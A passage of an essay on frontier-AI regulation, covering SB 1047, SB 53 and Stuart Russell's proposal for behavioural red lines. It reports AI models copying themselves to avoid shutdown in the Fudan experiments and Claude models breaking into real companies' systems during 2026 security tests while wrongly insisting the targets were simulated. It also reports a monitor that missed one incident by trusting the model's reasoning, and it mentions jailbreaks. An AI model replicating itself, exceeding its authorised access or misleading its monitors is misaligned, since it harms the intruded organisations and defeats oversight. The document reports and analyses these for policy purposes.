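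The Attorney General could sue a developer for damages or ask a court to order it to stop. For violations that caused injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. The bill barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers or breaches to the state.

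### The "bare minimum"

On 7 August 2024, while the Assembly was still considering the bill, Russell, Bengio, Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" and wrote that systems that could pose catastrophic risks faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. They noted that the bill created no licences, required no permission to train or release a model, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not hold them strictly liable for a catastrophe.

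Legislators then weakened the bill. According to TIME, the version the professors endorsed would have required developers to give reasonable assurance that a model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amendments on 19 and 22 August, and the final text required only reasonable care. An earlier version included a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final bill instead had a nine-member board, which would approve changes to the definition of a covered model.

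The paper in *Science* would have gone much further:

| Subject | Bengio and colleagues in *Science* | California Legislature, final SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | Developers show that risks stay within limits the government sets | Developers take reasonable care, and the state has to prove in court that they did not |
| Permission | Governments prepare to license and halt exceptionally capable systems | No licence, but a court can order a developer to stop |
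| Outside scrutiny | Auditors examine the model itself from the start of development | Auditors check compliance once a year |
| Trigger for the rules | Dangerous capabilities | Computing power and cost |
| Liability | Developers answer for harm they could have foreseen and prevented | Developers answer for violations of the act |
| Safety research | At least a third of AI research budgets | No spending requirement |
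| Information | Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Incident reports and whistleblower protection |

The first row matters most. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and explain themselves, but not to convince anyone else that a model was safe before releasing it. Russell supported the bill even though it left out that requirement, which was his main principle.

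### The case against the bill

TIME reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047. An open letter asking Newsom to veto the bill gathered 228 signatures, and three of Russell's fellow computer scientists at Berkeley headed the list.

Their most serious objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. One of the three, Joseph Gonzalez, wrote that the bill would kill the open development of models that research depends on, including AI safety research. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, or control what other people do to it, so a cautious company might stop publishing.

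Wiener had already changed the bill in response. A developer no longer had to be able to shut down copies outside its control, and anyone who modified a model heavily enough became responsible for the result. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters emphasised that developers could still publish a covered model after testing it. But the tests had to cover what others might do afterwards, including removing the safeguards. This requirement could have been hard for a very capable open model to meet, but it was reasonable because a safeguard that strangers can remove gives the public little protection.

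Opponents also feared that the bill would hurt start-ups. The professors answered that few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model. That addresses the direct cost of the rules, but several founders who signed the *Open Letter* ran companies that build on larger developers' open models, and those companies would suffer if the developers stopped releasing them. The start-up objection therefore depended on the objection about open models.

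Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that companies unsure what a court would consider reasonable care would all copy one another, and safety practice would stop changing. The bill partly supported his argument, since it allowed a court to compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors. But the court could also consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, which would reward a company for doing better.

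Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of the models, and a trade group's policy director dismissed the harms as theoretical. The professors replied that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not object to being accountable for them. Events have since weakened the claim that the harms were theoretical. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, though these incidents fall well short of the critical harms in SB 1047.

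One signatory also objected to "vague and overly broad regulations from a single state". The four professors agreed that federal rules would be better. But they wrote that Congress was gridlocked and that the Supreme Court had just reduced federal agencies' authority to interpret the laws they enforce. California had led on privacy and green energy, and its rules would apply to any developer doing business there. The bill also would not apply where federal law overrode it.

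### The veto and the size of models

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California might have to act without Congress, but wanted rules based on evidence.

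In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor was saying the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He also regretted that Newsom's office had not raised its criticisms while there was time to amend the bill. A bill can have both faults, however, because a size threshold can miss a dangerous small model and also burden harmless uses of a large one.

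In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a forum discussion, that count includes the later stages of training (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). Those models were therefore below SB 1047's threshold, and the bill would not have covered them.

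This supports Newsom's conclusion more than his reasoning. He had warned about small, specialised models, but these were general-purpose models that Anthropic had learned to train more efficiently. Readers could have predicted this from the paper in *Science*, in which Bengio and colleagues reported that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.6 × 10^25 in 2026.

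The threshold might still have caught the most powerful models. In the backslashN discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, so Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more. He also suggested that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, newer methods could produce an equally capable model with about 10^26. If he is right, a fixed threshold would cover the first models with a dangerous ability but soon miss equally capable ones that more developers could afford to train.

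SB 1047 allowed for some of this. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million cost requirement, so cheaper models would still have been exempt. That was a good reason to amend the bill, but a weaker one to have no rule at all. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

There is not yet agreement on a better measure than computing power. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects ability more closely than computing power does, but it does not account for later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. The triggers in the *Science* paper would track dangerous capabilities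 directly, but they depend on tests that its authors considered unreliable.

### SB 53 and SB 813

Russell supported two further Californian bills in 2025, both milder than SB 1047. In April he signed a letter, published by the AI policy organisation Fathom (2025), in support of SB 813. Under the bill, independent bodies accredited by the Attorney General would write safety standards, and developers who chose to follow them would receive some legal protections. The letter describes the scheme as "entirely voluntary". That is hard to reconcile with Russell's demand a year earlier for strict regulation instead of voluntary codes, although outside experts as well as companies would have helped to write these standards. The signatories acknowledged that they might disagree about what else was needed.

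Wiener also introduced SB 53, which followed the advice of a working group that Newsom had set up after the veto. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. The group recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". The legislature passed the bill in September 2025 and Newsom signed it that month.

The new law dropped the $100 million cost requirement but kept the computing threshold, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The main duties apply to developers that have trained such a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each frontier model they release. The law defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than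 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Senator Scott Wiener also kept whistleblower protection, incident reporting and a plan for a public computing cluster. Developers have 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report most critical incidents. They must also report a model that deceives them about how well its safeguards are working, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's office calls this requirement the first in the world.

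SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it creates no new liability for harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but prescribes no particular standard. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law omits this requirement. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

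Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of more than $10 million for a first violation that caused harm and involved a model trained from scratch, because the bill covered such models only if their training computation cost more than $100 million.

Russell nevertheless urged Newsom to sign SB 53. He praised the legislature for dealing with the issue "in such a thoughtful manner" and again compared AI companies with sandwich shops. Thirteen months earlier, he had called a stronger bill the bare minimum, so he presumably saw SB 53 as better than nothing. It required companies to publish information they could previously withhold, but a company could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

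By October 2026 New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November Newsom's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in California (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

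## The proposal for behavioural red lines and its fate by 2026

SB 1047 would have left the courts to decide which risks were unreasonable. Since 2023 Russell had also been working on a more specific rule. It would name things an AI system must never do, whether or not a human asks for them, and require the developer to prove before release that the system will not do them. He calls such a prohibition a behavioural red line.

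Russell's argument dates from his December 2023 statement to the Senate. He said that "safe" was too vague a requirement, so developers should at least prove that a system would not do certain obviously unacceptable things. His examples were copying itself, breaking into other computer systems, revealing classified information that matters to national security, and defaming real people. If a system did any of these things, the provider would have to terminate it immediately and take it off the market, and might also have to pay a fine.

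Russell called the requirements "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety". He also expected that meeting them would require developers to learn how to make AI predictable and controllable, which he saw as a useful side effect.

The weakest step is the claim that everything on the list is obviously unacceptable. A newspaper that defames someone pays damages and carries on publishing. In July 2023 Russell had told the Senate that ChatGPT had falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of paying bribes, and then that systems which defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". Taken literally, his rule would have removed ChatGPT from the market over mistakes that courts can deal with one at a time.

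### From the Senate to the World Economic Forum

Russell seems to have cared more about the research that the rule would force than about any single red line. His slogan for this idea became the title of a December 2023 London Futurists podcast, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he called the phrase "making AI safe" a "conceptual trap". It suggests that engineers can build a powerful system first and add safety later, whereas he wants designs that are safe from the start, with mathematical guarantees.

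Russell repeated the slogan in a 2024 essay for UNESCO, "Make AI safe or make safe AI?". He wanted to forbid even failed attempts at self-replication, because they "indicate unacceptable intent" and because a system that can copy itself to other machines can escape being switched off. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) quotes the essay's entry on self-replication.

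The fullest version of the proposal is the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI published in March 2025. It distinguishes behavioural red lines, which restrict AI systems, from usage red lines, which restrict people. The EU's AI Act, for instance, limits how people may use AI for video surveillance. A behavioural line would stop an AI agent from spying on someone through a webcam, even if this helped it carry out a legitimate request. Governments typically enforce usage lines after a violation, but they can also enforce behavioural lines in advance, for example through design requirements.

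Ideally, a red line would have three properties:

- Clarity: the behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation does severe harm and plainly conflicts with society's norms.
- Universality: the line applies in every context, country and period.

The article adds that complying with a red line should be difficult and take much more than an output filter, because otherwise the red line would not improve safety engineering. Russell had described that improvement to the Senate as a side effect, but the article makes it part of the purpose.

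The article then gives nine examples. An AI system must not:

- copy itself autonomously;
- break into computer systems;
- help malicious actors to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- physically attack people, except possibly in authorised military uses that comply with the laws of war;
- pretend to be human;
- defame real people;
- carry out unauthorised surveillance;
- pass on private information without authorisation, unless the law requires it;
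- discriminate.

Russell and his co-authors stress that including a line on the list "does not imply that we advocate for its implementation in regulations". They acknowledge that several of the examples lack some of the desired properties. Defamation law, for instance, has grey areas and differs between countries, and discrimination law protects different groups in different countries. The article therefore falls short of a legislative proposal, and it leaves open which lines Russell would want in law.

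### Self-replication and weapons advice

Self-replication comes closest to having all three properties. In his UNESCO essay, Russell describes it as "relatively easy to define and check for algorithmically", at least for simple attempts. Few people would defend a system that spreads to other machines to avoid being switched off.

Even here, a regulator would have to decide what counts as self-replication and how to test for it. Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, counted a system as self-replicating if, without human help, it created a separate, running copy of itself with the same functions on a machine it could access. They gave 32 language models the tools to operate a computer, told each one to copy itself, and let it try ten times. Eleven succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal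 computer, to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported minimal risk from stronger models, but they had tested component skills, such as installing some other model on a server, rather than the whole task.

Pan and colleagues concluded that AI systems had already crossed the self-replication line. That is true of the line in the Beijing statement, which, like most of the lines there, forbids an ability. Russell's version forbids an act, so a system that could copy itself but never tried to would comply. Banning the ability would catch the danger earlier, but it might also rule out any model that is good at managing servers. Banning only the act would allow such models, but developers would then have to show what a capable system will do, which is harder to test than what it can do.

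The Fudan researchers had also told the systems to copy themselves. That instruction makes no difference under the Forum article's general definition, because a behavioural red line applies even when a human requests the behaviour. But a company that tells an AI agent to install a second copy of its own model on another server may just be adding capacity. The rule probably needs an exception for authorised copies, and someone would have to define what counts as authorised.

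In another trial, the researchers told one system to keep itself running through an upgrade that would shut it down. It copied itself to another machine, which it had not been told to do. The instruction to keep running encouraged this, so the trial is weak evidence that systems will try to escape unprompted. Segerie, who helped organise a later campaign for red lines, wrote that research had shown that self-replication was possible in principle, but that current systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet.

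Weapons advice is at least as obviously unacceptable. Russell's July 2023 testimony cites an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students and offered practical help with obtaining them. It is less certain that this red line applies universally, since some states keep nuclear weapons legally. The Forum article avoids the problem by mentioning only malicious actors.

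The main difficulty is defining the red line clearly because, by the article's own account, whether advice is effective depends on the user's intent and prior knowledge. The same paragraph might be useless to a beginner, routine for a vaccine researcher and the missing step for a trained terrorist.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests how to clarify vague red lines. Policymakers and experts would first describe some behaviour that is clearly acceptable and some that is clearly not, then work through the cases in between until little ambiguity remained. Courts often make vague rules usable in a similar way, so vagueness is probably the least serious objection to red lines. For biological weapons, the post would forbid detailed, actionable help to an "unauthorised user". But a model usually cannot tell from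 a question who is asking, so this line would also require a way to check users' identities.

### Whether anyone could comply

Evasion is a harder problem, because people can get around a model's restrictions with specially written prompts (jailbreaks). The OECD post points out that attackers deliberately search for jailbreaks, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts proves little. Developers would have to show that the model behaves properly for essentially all inputs.

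Open models are even harder. Russell told the Senate in December 2023 that it was "trivially easy" to remove their guardrails. He proposed that every copy should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Anyone able to remove the guardrails could presumably remove that code too, so the proposal would work only if combined with his other idea, chips that do not run unapproved software.

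The most serious objection, which Russell had largely conceded in 2023, is that nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will stay within the red lines. The OECD post supports red lines, but its answer to whether developers of current language models could provide such a proof is "probably they cannot". It adds that better analysis would probably show that the models do cross the lines, because developers train them to imitate people, who do many of the forbidden things. Like Russell, the post argues that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, regardless of what developers can currently achieve.

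Russell gave a shorter reply in September 2025, at the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement. He said companies could comply by not building AGI until they knew how to make it safe. This answers the complaint that the rule is impossible to obey, since a company can always wait. But most of the Forum's nine lines concern things that existing chatbots and agents can do, and their developers have no proofs either. If regulators insisted on proof, the rule would stop today's products as well as AGI, and Russell didn't say in this reply whether he would accept that.

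The Forum article calls formal proof the "gold standard" but allows other approaches, including a safety case, and elsewhere asks for "high-confidence guarantees". China already has a roughly similar rule. According to the OECD post, providers of generative AI there must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. Chinese companies do release chatbots, so their regulators evidently accept something less than proof. The example suggests that a government can require developers of language models to show that their models comply. It is an awkward precedent for Russell, though, because the rule's purpose is partly censorship, and an occasional failure to block prohibited content does far less damage than a successful cyberattack would.

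### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI systems gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems, one of the behaviours on Russell's list. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, described four such incidents involving its Claude models during security tests. In each test, a model was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up meant that it did. The models were running without the safeguards against cyberattack that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is normal in such tests.

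When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, it regarded them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets they believed were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with stronger evidence that it was not, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

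On the Forum's wording, these models crossed the line, because they entered computers without the owners' permission. There is good reason to blame the testers as well, since they ordered an attack and gave the models false information about where it would take place. But a behavioural line applies whatever a human has asked for, and the organisations whose systems the models entered suffered the same intrusion regardless of who was at fault.

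The answer is less clear if crossing the line requires bad intent, which was Russell's reason for including failed attempts at self-replication. Anthropic had access to the models' written reasoning and internal activity, but acknowledged that in July it had still relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. One of its automatic monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. An outside regulator would find it even harder to establish intent. The incidents are therefore a strong argument for defining red lines by what a system does.

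Russell's 2023 rule would have required Anthropic to terminate the models and withdraw any that were on the market. It probably would not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during the kind of tests Anthropic runs before release, and developers would need such tests to produce the evidence the rule requires. To help here, a rule would also have had to cover testing, for example by requiring developers to prove that the test environment is isolated from the internet. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

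In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case that isolation would not have dealt with. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

A developer would also have had to show before release that the model would not break into systems. Anthropic could not have shown this for Mythos 5 on its own. Its pre-release audits had not revealed how serious the problem was. In a simulated version of the test, the model took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

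Anthropic could have made a better case for the finished product, since it found that the safeguards on a related model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The outcome would then depend on whether a regulator accepted a badly behaved model inside good filters. The Forum article treats built-in safeguards as a second layer, for use when the safety case fails. Relying mainly on them is what Russell means by making AI safe instead of making safe AI.

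Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation.

### The campaign for an agreement

Russell is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded in 2024, which has been his main platform for these ideas. It had 136 affiliated organisations by January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). *Why AI Safety Needs a Voice* summarises a session at which Russell again argued for behavioural red lines with proof before deployment.

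CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, co-organised the Global Call with two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. It asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) reports that more than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio presented the call to the UN Security Council the same week.

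The text of the Call doesn't name any red lines, which made it easy to sign but also easy to mock. Gizmodo summed it up as "Let's just agree to something. Anything." Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* said the signatories would struggle to turn words into action. The campaign had set governments a deadline of 15 months while its own experts were still discussing what to forbid. Later that year, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors to identify unacceptable risks, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

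In October 2025 Russell signed a broader statement from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it. Russell said this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice, the prohibition would forbid a class of systems until developers met a condition that nobody yet knew how to meet, a position close to his reply at the launch of the Global Call.

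By February 2026 he was appealing more directly to governments. At the AI summit in Delhi he told NDTV that nearly all the leading chief executives admitted there was an enormous risk to humanity, and that some privately wished they could stop. He said one had told him that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate. That remark can't be checked, since the conversation was private and the executive unnamed. But in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said they wanted to stop, though only if everyone else did. If so, an enforceable agreement would give them what they say they want. Later that month, at a conference that IASEAI held with UNESCO in Paris, he said that AI systems' behaviour and test results were giving "flashing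 warning signals", according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

In June he asked in The Guardian whether it would take such a disaster for governments to regulate AI. According to the news site AInauten's summary, he wanted licences and minimum safety standards for frontier AI before companies build or release it. Days earlier the US government had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on security grounds, and Anthropic had withdrawn both models. The episode showed that a government could take a frontier model off the market within days. But the government had published no safety criteria, so a developer could not have known in advance what it had to prove.

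Less than a month before the deadline set by the Global Call for AI Red Lines, governments do not appear to have reached the agreement it seeks. The Global Call was still asking for one in July 2026, by then with the support of more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations. The arrangement that the United States and China reached in September sets no limits on what AI systems may do. Usage red lines have had more success, such as the EU AI Act's bans on social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. A government can adopt such a ban by telling people what not to do, whereas a behavioural red line that requires proof before release might oblige it to keep its own companies' best models off the market.
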